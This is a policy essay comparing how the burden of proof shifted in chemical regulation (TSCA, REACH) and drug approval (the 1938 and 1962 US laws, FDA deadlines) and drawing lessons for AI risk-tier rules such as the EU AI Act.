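Legislators have been shifting the burden of proof for industrial chemicals since the 1970s, so the record is much longer than the one for AI. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), chemicals already on sale could stay on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proved they were dangerous. In 2016 Congress required EPA to reach a conclusion about each new chemical before anyone could manufacture it. The EU had gone further in 2006 with REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which requires companies to supply safety data on both old and new chemicals.

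### The circle in the 1976 law

About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979, and their makers did not have to test them. According to government auditors quoted by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005), EPA could order tests only after determining that a chemical warranted them, based on information about its risk or about its production and people's exposure to it. If nobody had studied a chemical, EPA would have needed the tests to get the evidence of risk that could justify ordering them.

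EPA could also use information about production and exposure to require tests on a widely used chemical without any sign of harm. But it had to issue a separate regulation each time, which was slow, and by 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. Companies had to report evidence of a substantial risk only if they had it, so the law also gave them a reason not to look for it.

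GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified in 2009 that EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals as unreasonable risks since 1976. Other agencies also regulate chemicals, and companies sometimes withdraw products themselves, so the low number doesn't prove that EPA missed many dangerous chemicals. Asbestos is a better test of the law because hardly anyone disputed that it was dangerous.

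### The asbestos ruling

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral fibre whose dust can cause lung cancer. EPA started work on it in 1979, appointed a panel that reviewed over a hundred studies, and concluded that asbestos was a potential carcinogen at every level of exposure. In 1989 it banned most asbestos products in three stages. EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as it discounted future costs. It put the cost at $450–800 million, or roughly $2–5 million per life.

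Companies sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban. The court agreed that EPA could use TSCA against asbestos and presumed that the regulation was valid until the challengers showed otherwise. But it cited the Benzene decision in holding that EPA bore the burden of showing that the products posed an unreasonable risk.

The formal standard of proof was fairly low. EPA needed "substantial evidence", which the judges described as less than the weight of the evidence, so it could have won even if the record also supported the opposite conclusion. EPA lost because of how many things it had to prove. TSCA required the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The judges took this to mean that EPA should start with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and calculate the costs and benefits of each option before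 moving to the next. EPA had compared a total ban only with no further regulation, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in timing.

The judges also objected to some of EPA's calculations. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives for $128–227 million, or $43–76 million each. EPA answered that the ban would save more lives after 2000, but it had chosen to count only the first 13 years. A worker who was 20 in 1989 would be at risk for decades longer. EPA had also declined to assess the products that would replace asbestos, some of which contained known carcinogens. This criticism seems fair, since a ban that moves workers from one carcinogen to another might not save anyone.

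EPA argued that the ban was reasonable because companies that could not find a substitute could seek waivers. The judges disagreed, because a company would have to convince EPA that it deserved one. By their reasoning, an agency that must justify a restriction can't reduce that burden by letting companies prove they should be exempt. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem for its list of high-risk uses, because the legislators themselves set the default and wrote the exemption.

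The ruling left EPA free to ban asbestos products that companies had already stopped making. The agency asked the court to clarify this point, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1992). Most of what remained of the ban therefore cost companies nothing. Rothschild (2024), in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, reports that lawyers long considered TSCA a dead letter and that EPA did not try to ban another chemical after the decision. Tight budgets and politics may also have discouraged the agency, but losing on asbestos after ten years of work was a strong reason not to try again with a chemical whose dangers were less clear.

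Much of what EPA failed to prove about asbestos concerned the remedy, and a tier system can make that proof unnecessary. An authority that shows a CV-ranking system to be high-risk under the AI Act doesn't also have to show that human oversight is the least burdensome way to protect applicants, because the Act already sets the duties for that tier. An American law that let an agency choose a remedy for each dangerous model could recreate EPA's problem, especially if it required the least burdensome remedy that works.

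### A decision on every new chemical

Under the 1976 law, a company with a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days before making it and could go ahead if EPA had not acted by then. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, testified that 80% of new chemicals between 1976 and 2016 went into commerce without a formal safety review (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). Some did so because EPA was reasonably confident they were safe, and others because the 90 days ran out.

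Since 2016, a company has had to wait for EPA's decision before making a new chemical. If EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, the company can make it freely. If EPA finds that the chemical may present such a risk, or that it lacks the information to judge, it has to impose whatever restrictions are needed to protect people. EPA can also order tests on a new chemical without first showing a risk, whereas under the old law it needed evidence of risk to order the tests that could provide that evidence.

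The reform also changed what happens when EPA is slow to review a chemical. The delay used to let the chemical onto the market, with the public bearing the risk. Now it keeps the chemical off the market, and the company bears the cost. Slow reviews are normal. GAO found that, of the reviews EPA completed from 2017 to 2022, typically less than 10% were finished within 90 days.

Most new chemicals now end up with restrictions. Richard Engler, a former EPA official who testified for an industry coalition, put the share at 85–90%. He compared EPA to a regulator who makes every beach owner provide shark cages because sharks and swimmers share the ocean, even if no shark is nearby. He believes EPA demands about 99% confidence that a chemical is safe, although the law's phrase "not likely" suggests a line near 50%. If he is right, officials have raised the standard of proof well above the one Congress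 wrote.

But a high rate of restriction doesn't by itself show that EPA is too strict. A restriction usually lets the company sell the chemical under conditions, such as limits on workers' exposure, so over-classification costs much less than a ban. A regulator may therefore be right to restrict many chemicals that are probably harmless. Engler replies that customers avoid restricted chemicals, so a restriction costs more than the protective equipment alone.

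Some evidence suggests that the review discourages new chemicals. EPA received 2,623 notices between the 2016 reform and November 2024, or about 310 a year, but only 192 in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025). Requests for exemptions, such as the one for chemicals made in low volumes, averaged about 300 a year and fell to 242. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show how much of the decline the reform caused, since companies may also have had fewer products to submit.

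GAO's auditors also drew a random sample from 519 recent notices and interviewed 19 of the manufacturers that had submitted them. Sixteen reported delays. Ten said the review process had hurt them financially, six said it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones, and four said it had harmed innovation. The auditors warned that the sample was too small to generalise from and did not independently check the companies' claims. The sample also excluded companies that had given up before sending a notice, so it may understate the effect.

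The manufacturers mostly blamed the delays on EPA's shortage of staff and expertise. At the Senate hearing, Freedhoff said that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the previous year, including a third of the lawyers who supported its work on chemical safety. Engler, who disagreed with Freedhoff on much else, also wanted EPA to have enough resources, and testified that missing data was not the main cause of delays. Some of what companies attribute to the burden of proof therefore results from EPA having too few people for the thousands of decisions it has to make.

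A mandatory review of every AI tool on a sensitive list would have the same weakness. South Korea's confirmation procedure is less vulnerable because it is voluntary.

### Chemicals already on sale after 2016

The 2016 reform helped EPA with existing chemicals too. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. It also set deadlines for reviewing chemicals that EPA selects. But existing chemicals stay on sale during the review, and EPA still has to show they are dangerous. GAO found in 2023 that EPA had defined the scope of its reviews of the first ten chemicals on time, then missed all but one of the later deadlines.

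In September 2026, EPA lost another case in the Fifth Circuit, this time over methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes have killed people stripping paint. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, reports that the court threw out both EPA's 2024 restrictions on the solvent and the finding of unreasonable risk they rested on. The court held that EPA needed substantial evidence under the new law too, and could not dismiss information in the record without a robust justification. EPA now has to reconsider both the restrictions and the finding.

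The judges in the asbestos case had mostly objected to the choice of remedy, but this court also rejected the finding of risk. Removing the "least burdensome" requirement therefore did not make EPA's cases easy to defend. This is only one ruling, and a better assessment might hold up in court, but reviewing methylene chloride has already taken years.

Together, these rules favour old chemicals. A new solvent has to wait for a decision, while an older and possibly more dangerous one stays on sale until EPA builds a case against it. At the hearing, Senator John Curtis described aircraft that must use an environmentally inferior chemical in the cargo hold, although EPA has approved a safer alternative for the passenger cabin. The EU's exception for AI systems on sale before December 2027 could similarly favour older systems.

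### Data before sale in the EU

Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Across the Pond*, officials may then evaluate whether the company has shown that people can make and use the substance safely. The company must provide more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. From 10 tonnes, it must also assess the substance's safety, and if the substance is hazardous, the assessment must cover how customers will use it.

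ECHA checks that each registration file is complete before it issues a registration number, but at that stage it doesn't judge whether the contents are adequate. REACH thus gives every company the burden of production, while who bears the burden of persuasion depends on how dangerous the substance is.

For the most dangerous substances, the company can bear both burdens. Authorities first have to identify a "substance of very high concern", for example because it causes cancer. If the EU then adds it to the authorisation list, companies need permission for each use. GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a 2007 comparison of the US and EU laws, explains that a company generally has to show that it can adequately control the risks or otherwise ensure safe use. By late 2025 the authorities had identified about 250 such substances, and roughly 60 of them required permission.

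In 2016 the European Commission authorised a company to keep selling two lead pigments for uses such as road markings, although it was unclear whether safer alternatives were available. Sweden challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court annulled it in *Sweden v Commission* (2019). The court held that the applicant had to prove that there were no suitable alternatives, so the Commission could not grant authorisation while the question remained uncertain. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2021.

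The ruling may matter for the AI Act because REACH allows permission only "if it is shown" that certain conditions are met, which resembles the "can demonstrate" wording in the Commission's draft AI guidelines. A court that read the AI Act the same way would rule against the formatter's maker if the evidence were evenly balanced. But the guidelines do not bind the court, unlike the REACH wording, which is part of the regulation.

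The authorities can restrict any other registered substance only if they show that it poses an unacceptable risk that needs action across the EU. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares the case, and expert committees review it. This is closer to the American rule than supporters of REACH sometimes suggest. The main difference is that EU officials start with data from the companies and can demand missing tests without first proving that the substance is dangerous.

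### What the registrations contained

Companies had registered about 21,500 substances under REACH by the last deadline for existing chemicals in 2018. EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 existing chemicals in its first three decades under TSCA. The numbers are not directly comparable, because many REACH files relied on old studies or on data about similar substances. But they leave little doubt that companies produce far more data when sales depend on it than when an agency must justify each request.

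The quality of the data was uneven. Two German government agencies examined the files for roughly 1,800 substances sold in the largest volumes. They found in 2018 that about a third lacked required information on at least one important question, such as whether the substance harms unborn children. The agencies could not judge many of the others without a closer review. Companies often argued that data on a similar substance made a test unnecessary, but did not always justify the comparison.

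An inadequate file doesn't mean a substance is dangerous, but the companies had kept selling without meeting the burden that was supposed to be a condition of sale. The original regulation required ECHA to check only 5% of the files in each tonnage band. EU legislators raised this to 20% in 2020. The AI Act sets no minimum share of providers' exemption assessments that authorities must check. The REACH record suggests that many of these assessments will be poor, though a company has less to get wrong in a page or two than in a file of toxicology studies.

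The health benefits are much less certain than the number of registrations. In 2003, before the EU adopted REACH, the European Commission estimated that the regulation would cost €2.8–5.2 billion and could bring health benefits of about €50 billion over 30 years. The benefit figure was an illustration, which assumed that chemicals cause 1% of all disease in the EU and that REACH would prevent a tenth of that. If REACH prevented only a hundredth, the benefit would be €5 billion and might not cover the cost. Cancers can take decades to appear, so even a large benefit would be hard to detect in health statistics yet.

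Whatever REACH achieved also had causes other than the burden of proof. The EU created a new agency to run the system, and GAO noted in its comparison that REACH requires companies to disclose more to the public than TSCA does. Customers can avoid a chemical once they know it is on the list of substances of very high concern, even if its use is not restricted. An AI law could require similar disclosure without making developers prove that their systems are low-risk.

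REACH limits the burden on small firms by requiring companies that sell the same substance to register it jointly and share the cost of tests, and by charging small firms lower fees. If a set of studies costs €300,000, ten companies might pay €30,000 each. A small firm that is the only maker of a substance has to pay for everything itself. If it sells five tonnes a year, even a €50,000 file adds €10,000 to the cost of each tonne in the first year. The maker of a CV formatter would usually be in the same position, because its competitors sell different software and couldn't use its tests.

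### Old and new substances

Before REACH, the EU treated new substances much more strictly than old ones. It listed more than 100,000 substances that were on the market by September 1981 and let companies keep selling them without further tests. Companies had to notify authorities and provide test data for any newer substance they sold in amounts of 10 kilograms or more a year. Public authorities had to assess the risks of the old substances themselves, and they put only about 140 on their priority lists.

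A company could therefore avoid tests by using an old substance instead of inventing a safer one. REACH ended this by applying the same one-tonne threshold to old and new substances. It required data on old substances for the first time, raised the threshold for new ones a hundredfold, and introduced an exemption for research. New substances needed registration from June 2008, but companies that sold between 1 and 100 tonnes of an old substance had until 2018 to register it, unless it was especially hazardous.

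REACH is a poor test of whether putting the burden on companies reduces innovation. The rules became easier for a company that planned to sell 200 kilograms of a new substance. A company with an old product faced new costs, which might have left it less to spend on research. The financial crisis also began at about the same time. A change in patents or research spending after 2007 could come from any of these causes.

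The experience of some American companies suggests that a heavy burden of production doesn't have to slow a product's launch. Senator Kevin Cramer said at the 2026 hearing that Europe and Asia approve specialised chip-making chemicals in under three months, while the semiconductor industry reports that bringing one to the US market can require up to 15 years of testing. Engler said many of his coalition's members had given up on the US market and registered their products elsewhere, including in Europe, where the process was more predictable. Both men were arguing for looser American rules, but their comparison also favours REACH, which exempts small volumes and doesn't make a company wait for an official to approve each substance.

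### Companies that classify their own chemicals

EU companies also have to classify the hazards of their chemicals, for example as flammable or toxic if swallowed. For several thousand substances, the EU has set some or all of the classification, and companies must use it. For other hazards, each company evaluates the evidence itself, labels its product accordingly and reports the classification to ECHA, which publishes it in an inventory. The AI Act's exemption for listed uses works similarly.

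In the inventory, companies sometimes classify the same substance differently. One may report that it damages the eyes, while another reports no hazard. Sometimes both are right, because their products contain different impurities or come in different physical forms. In other cases they used different studies or interpreted the same study differently. EU law requires them to make every effort to agree, but it has no rule for whose classification should prevail if they can't.

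Regulators can use such disagreements to decide which classifications to check. If 40 companies report that a substance can cause cancer and two do not, ECHA has reason to question the two, although the 40 may all have copied the same mistake. In 2024 legislators amended the rules so that a company must give its reasons if its classification is milder than the most severe one in the inventory. This places a small burden of production on the company most likely to have under-classified.

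AI regulators will find it harder to make such comparisons, because two tools that rank CVs may use different models and instructions, whereas a pure solvent is the same substance whoever sells it. Still, an authority could group exempted tools by purpose and look for outliers. If 30 makers of CV-ranking software classify their products as high-risk and one claims that its product performs a narrow procedural task, the authority should probably examine that one first.

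Chemical hazard classes also differ from the AI Act's risk tiers because they describe a substance's properties, not its use. A company can classify a liquid as corrosive without knowing whether customers will keep it in a sealed tank or a kitchen cupboard, whereas the Act classifies recruitment software by its purpose. Hazard classes are closer to frontier developers' tiers, which depend on what a model can do before anyone adds safeguards.

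### Reform in late 2026

Some members of Congress want to move part of the US burden of proof back to EPA. According to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Wiley, a House committee released a draft bill in January and a Senate committee another in February. The House draft would change many parts of the law, including the rules for existing chemicals, while the Senate draft focuses on new chemicals. The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026) describes much of the Senate draft as reducing the burden of evidence.

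The most important change in the Senate draft is a higher standard of proof. EPA can currently restrict a new chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk. Under the draft, it would have to find that the chemical is more likely than not to present one. Senator Alex Padilla objected that EPA could then do nothing about a chemical with a 45% chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Engler, who had suggested the wording, said he wanted to give EPA some direction on how certain it has to be.

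The draft could also bring back the circular requirement in the 1976 law. Freedhoff warned that EPA might be unable to get the information it needs unless it was already sure that a chemical was more likely than not to be dangerous. A legislature could avoid this by requiring only a reasonable suspicion to order a test but stronger evidence to impose a lasting restriction. Article 80 of the AI Act takes a similar approach to exempted systems.

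Congress has postponed the decision by extending EPA's power to charge companies fees only until 11 December 2026, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026). In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) writes that the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees but is unlikely to make more substantive changes. Democrats, several of whom criticised the Senate draft, will control both chambers from January.

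The EU has also put off a larger reform. In August, The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reported that nobody expected major changes to REACH in the near future. In June, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to simplify the rules on classifying, packaging and labelling chemicals, according to EUbusiness' *EU reaches deal to simplify rules for the chemicals sector* (2026). The basic requirement to register a substance before selling it remains.

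### Differences between chemicals and AI systems

A burden of proof on the maker is easier to apply to chemicals than to AI systems. A molecule doesn't change, so a study of it from 1995 may still be useful. Laboratories also follow internationally agreed test methods. The maker of software that ranks CVs might replace the underlying model twice a year and need new evidence each time. Regulators also have no agreed set of tests for recruitment software, so they could not easily tell whether a provider's file was complete, which is the one thing ECHA checks for every registration.

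AI may be easier to test than chemicals. A carcinogen's effects can take 30 years to appear, and researchers then struggle to separate them from the effects of smoking or other workplace chemicals. A regulator with access to a CV-ranking tool can find out in a day whether it scores identical CVs differently when the applicant's name changes. If makers had to provide that access, regulators would avoid much of the trouble that EPA had under the 1976 law, even if they still had to prove that a tool was high-risk.

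REACH's tonnage bands could also have an equivalent in AI. A legislature might ask for a short description of a tool that screens a few hundred applicants a year and a field study of one that screens a million. Applicants are fairly easy to count, and their number is a rough guide to how much harm a mistake could do. The number of users would be a poor guide for frontier models, because a single user might cause a catastrophe.

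## What happened when the burden shifted for drugs

Since 1938, American drug makers have had to provide evidence that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Congress made the burden much heavier in 1962, and within a decade some economists and doctors were arguing that patients had lost more than they gained.

### The 1938 and 1962 laws

In 1937 an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed over 100 Americans. Congress responded with a law that put the burden of production on companies, which had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a new drug's safety. But according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

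In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that some pregnant women abroad took for morning sickness. The drug could have gone on sale if the FDA had not acted within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the company had too little clinical evidence, especially about long-term toxicity. By late 1961 foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and thousands of cases eventually emerged worldwide.

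The 1938 law also let companies give patients unapproved drugs as experiments, with almost no supervision. Nearly 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, and the FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects in the country. The political scientist David Seidman wrote in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that the United States had escaped a larger disaster through luck and a kind of courage that no system should count on.

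In October 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so a drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. Companies also had to submit their plans before testing a drug on people, and show that the drug worked with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies. The effectiveness requirement drew most of the later criticism, and it had little to do with thalidomide, which was dangerous rather than ineffective.

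### Peltzman's estimate of the losses

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a cost-benefit analysis of the 1962 law. He counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active compound nobody has sold before. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he related their number to earlier changes in demand, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He used this relationship to predict how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law.

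The number of new drugs introduced averaged 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman's model predicted no such fall, and he attributed the whole difference to the 1962 law.

The law might still have been worthwhile if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that demand for a drug would fall once doctors who had believed exaggerated claims gained experience with it. He compared demand for new drugs soon after launch and four years later, and found little difference, even before 1962. He also looked at evaluations by hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association. As Grabowski reports in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976), Peltzman concluded that at most about 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective before the law, and roughly the same share afterwards.

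According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated that buying fewer ineffective drugs saved about $100 million a year. He put the losses from fewer new drugs and less information about them at $300–400 million, since the law also restricted what companies could claim. Weaker competition cost consumers roughly another $50 million, which made the estimated net loss about $250–350 million a year.

His conclusions about safety were more tentative. He thought the law had so far neither prevented much harm nor held back any extraordinary treatment, but that the FDA's procedures went too far in avoiding risk. He suggested that patients would probably be better off with faster access to major advances and a somewhat higher chance of another disaster like thalidomide.

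The dollar figures depend on the assumption that doctors' prescriptions are a fair measure of a drug's worth. At a 1973 Senate hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged this assumption by citing a drug that doctors often prescribed although most experts thought they should hardly use it. Seidman argues that doctors rarely learn much from their own patients without a large controlled experiment. Many patients recover anyway, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years with apparent success. Steady sales would then be weak evidence that the drug worked.

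### Other explanations for the fall

The FDA replied that the decline had started before 1962. Peltzman knew this, and argued that the relationship between demand and new drugs had changed with the law. His four-year averages only partly support the FDA's claim. New combinations and dosage forms were already falling, from 352 a year in 1955–58 to 239 in 1959–62, but new chemical entities rose from 42 to 44.

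The paperwork had been growing. Seidman cites the drug maker Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958 and 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962. The 1962 law passed in October, so the company had probably prepared most of that last submission under the old law. By 1968 an anaesthetic took about 72,000 pages.

A more serious weakness is that Peltzman's model included only demand. Companies might have found fewer drugs because they had already made the easy discoveries. Better methods of testing for toxicity might have raised costs whatever the law required. Thalidomide itself had frightened companies and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that fewer adventurous drugs would have entered testing even if the FDA's whole staff "had gone fishing".

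FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in Britain, France and West Germany, where Congress's law did not apply. Grabowski answered that those countries had tightened their own rules after thalidomide, though less than the United States. American companies also made 38–47% of prescription drug sales in Britain, so higher research costs in the United States would have reduced the number of new drugs in Britain too.

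The FDA's remaining argument was that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. This depends on who decides which drugs are important. Grabowski reproduces four lists that the agency drew up between 1971 and 1974. For 1959, the first list has 21 important drugs and the last has four. The totals for the eight years before the law and the eight years after it differ just as much:

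| FDA list | Important drugs, 1955–62 | Important drugs, 1963–70 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | 116 | 73 | 37% |
| 1972 | 49 | 39 | 20% |
| 1973 | 53 | 47 | 11% |
| 1974 | 35 | 34 | 3% |

Each new list showed a smaller decline, during years when the FDA was defending itself against Peltzman and others. Even so, the decline on every list is well below the 63% decline in all new chemical entities over the same periods. The law, or whatever else caused the decline, seems to have deprived patients of some important drugs but a larger share of minor ones.

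Critics eventually named specific drugs. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared what doctors could prescribe in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found that Britain had gained more from its extra drugs than it lost through side effects. Americans lacked the heart medicines practolol and oxprenolol, for example, which suited some asthma patients who could not take the American alternative. But practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s, so Americans avoided that harm by not having the drug.

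### Britain as a comparison

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain to try to separate the American law's effect on drug innovation from other causes of the decline. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963, but did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. Fewer remaining research opportunities, better toxicity tests and fear of another thalidomide should have affected both countries, so a larger decline in the United States would suggest that the law contributed.

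Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs that the United States discovered and introduced per million dollars of research fell about sixfold, from 0.232 to 0.039. The British number fell about threefold, from 0.408 to 0.144. If the American number would also have fallen threefold without the law, then the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new American drug.

Their regression gives a similar answer:

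log(*N*/*E*) = −0.49 − 0.85*D* − 0.10*T*₁ − 0.15*T*₂

*N* is the number of new American drugs in a year, and *E* is research spending about five years earlier. *D* is 0 until 1961 and 1 afterwards, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ count the years before and after 1960. Grabowski and colleagues took the figure of 0.15 from Britain, where research productivity fell by about 15% a year. The coefficient on *D* implies that the law multiplied the cost of each drug by e^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions of the model gave factors as low as 1.8. On these estimates, the law caused more than a third of the rise in costs over the decade.

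Grabowski and colleagues may have underestimated the American law's effect, because they treated the entire British decline as unrelated to regulation even though Britain had also tightened its rules. But they had only two years of British data from before 1962, and they counted only drugs introduced in the United States. After 1962, American companies increasingly launched their discoveries in Britain first, so some of the drugs missing from the American figures were delayed or on sale abroad.

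Britain also began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1971, which offers a rough second test. From 1966–70 to 1970–74, research productivity fell by 58% in Britain and by 26% in the United States. This fits the view that such a requirement is expensive, though Britain's applied to only part of the later period.

The higher costs also seem to have favoured large firms. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977) that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies.

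None of these studies isolates the effect of shifting the burden of proof, because Congress ended automatic approval in the same law that added effectiveness to what companies had to prove, raised the standard of evidence and took control of human trials. How officials used their new power mattered too. FDA staff told Seidman that a single sceptical reviewer had been able to block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. Under the 1938 rule, that reviewer would have had to object to each drug within 60 days, but after 1962 delay was enough to keep a drug off the market. The agency then removed some of the bottlenecks without any change in the law, and Wardell testified in 1974 that it had improved markedly.

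FDA officials also had reason to delay approvals. Commissioner Schmidt said the agency could find no congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

### The review of older drugs

Congress also applied the new standard to drugs already on sale. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the effectiveness of about 3,400 medicines that it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. Thirty panels of six experts examined evidence from the manufacturers on 16,000 approved uses. They rated only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. After years of further trials, hearings and lawsuits, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs approved in that period were ineffective.

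A third is far more than Peltzman's 10%. Part of the gap arises because Peltzman looked at new compounds, while the panels also reviewed combinations and new forms of old drugs, which were probably worse on average. The panels also wanted scientific evidence, whereas Peltzman relied partly on doctors' continued purchases.

The FDA's final category, drugs "lacking substantial evidence of effectiveness", includes drugs that would have passed a good trial if anyone had paid for one, so some of the third of drugs placed in it may have worked. But without the review, most of their makers would have had no reason to find out, and patients would have kept paying for the ones that did not work. The review's results are the best evidence for the 1962 law, because they show how little companies knew about whether their products worked when they did not have to prove it.

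The review also shows that a lenient interim rule can weaken a burden of proof. The old drugs stayed on sale while the FDA considered them, so a manufacturer with a doubtful product gained from every delay. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency opened a case on one group of stomach medicines in 1975 and reached a final decision in April 2022. A few other cases were still open then, and those drugs could remain on the market.

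### Faster reviews with the same burden

By the early 1990s, patients' groups and companies were complaining mostly about slow approvals. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, which it used to hire reviewers, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to 10, for others. Average review times dropped from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

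The 1992 law left the burden of proof on the companies. If the FDA misses one of the law's deadlines, it risks losing fees, but the drug stays off the market. The agency can also meet a deadline by refusing the application. The law's results are therefore evidence about speed and staffing, and they suggest that a shortage of reviewers caused some of the delay that critics blamed on the 1962 law.

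Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 years had been lost to unsafe drugs. They called the second figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed to the law the harm from every drug that the FDA had approved since 1992 and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

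That bound now looks much too low. It relied on voluntary reports to the FDA from patients, doctors and companies, which implied that the painkiller Vioxx had killed 1,349 people. Epidemiologists who compared patients of a Californian health plan estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, about 44% of them fatal. At the lower figure and 16.2 years lost per death, Vioxx alone took about 627,000 years of life, twice the highest estimate of the law's benefits. An FDA official dismissed such estimates as the product of a model full of assumptions. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, so the law may not be responsible for those deaths.

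*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined whether the FDA rushed approvals to meet its review deadlines. For priority drugs, the chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

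The finding is disputed. Carpenter corrected an earlier study after the FDA found errors in it, but the pattern remained. In the corrected figures, 15% of the drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the others (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the 2012 analysis also contained errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected for both, the link was no longer statistically significant. Both sides had an interest in the result, since Carpenter's own work was in question and Nardinelli was an FDA economist.

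If Carpenter and colleagues are right, a deadline can lower the standard of proof in practice without a change in the law, because a reviewer who still has doubts in the last week may approve a drug they would otherwise have questioned further. An authority that had to confirm AI risk tiers within 30 days could face the same pressure.

### Approval first and proof later

Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to approve drugs for serious diseases on weaker evidence, through a procedure called accelerated approval. The company shows that the drug improves a measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and must then run further trials to confirm that patients do better. This lowers the initial standard of proof but leaves the burden on the company.

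In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced protein deposits in the brain, although its two main trials had conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024, before finishing the trial meant to settle the question. Later trials of bevacizumab, a cancer drug, were completed but failed to show that it helped women with breast cancer live longer. The FDA revoked its approval for that use in 2011, more than three years after granting it.

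After an accelerated approval, the company can keep selling the drug unless the FDA acts, much as under the 1938 law. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* uses these two drugs and two others to question whether the FDA will reliably act on new evidence. It suggests letting someone else decide when to act, and cites the outside panels that reviewed the older drugs as a precedent. In 2022 Congress took the more modest step of letting the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before it approves a drug.

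The FDA has also recently relaxed its ordinary standard. It had usually read the 1962 law as requiring two successful trials, though in 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one with other supporting evidence. In September 2025 the agency explained how it would apply this option to some very rare genetic diseases, and in February 2026 its leaders announced that one trial with supporting evidence would become the default.

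If a useless drug has the conventional 2.5% chance of passing one trial, its chance of passing two independent trials is only about 0.06%. The company has the burden of proof whether the rule requires one trial or two, but a useless drug could be up to 40 times as likely to reach patients if one is enough. Good supporting evidence would make up some of the difference.

### Trials, updates and uses

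The 1962 law made companies prove that their drugs worked, whereas a rule about risk tiers concerns only harm. The maker of a CV-ranking tool can argue that it is low-risk without showing that it finds better employees. In that respect, a rule that made developers prove low risk would be closer to the 1938 law. The losses Peltzman estimated depend heavily on the cost of proving that drugs work, so they probably overstate what such a rule would cost.

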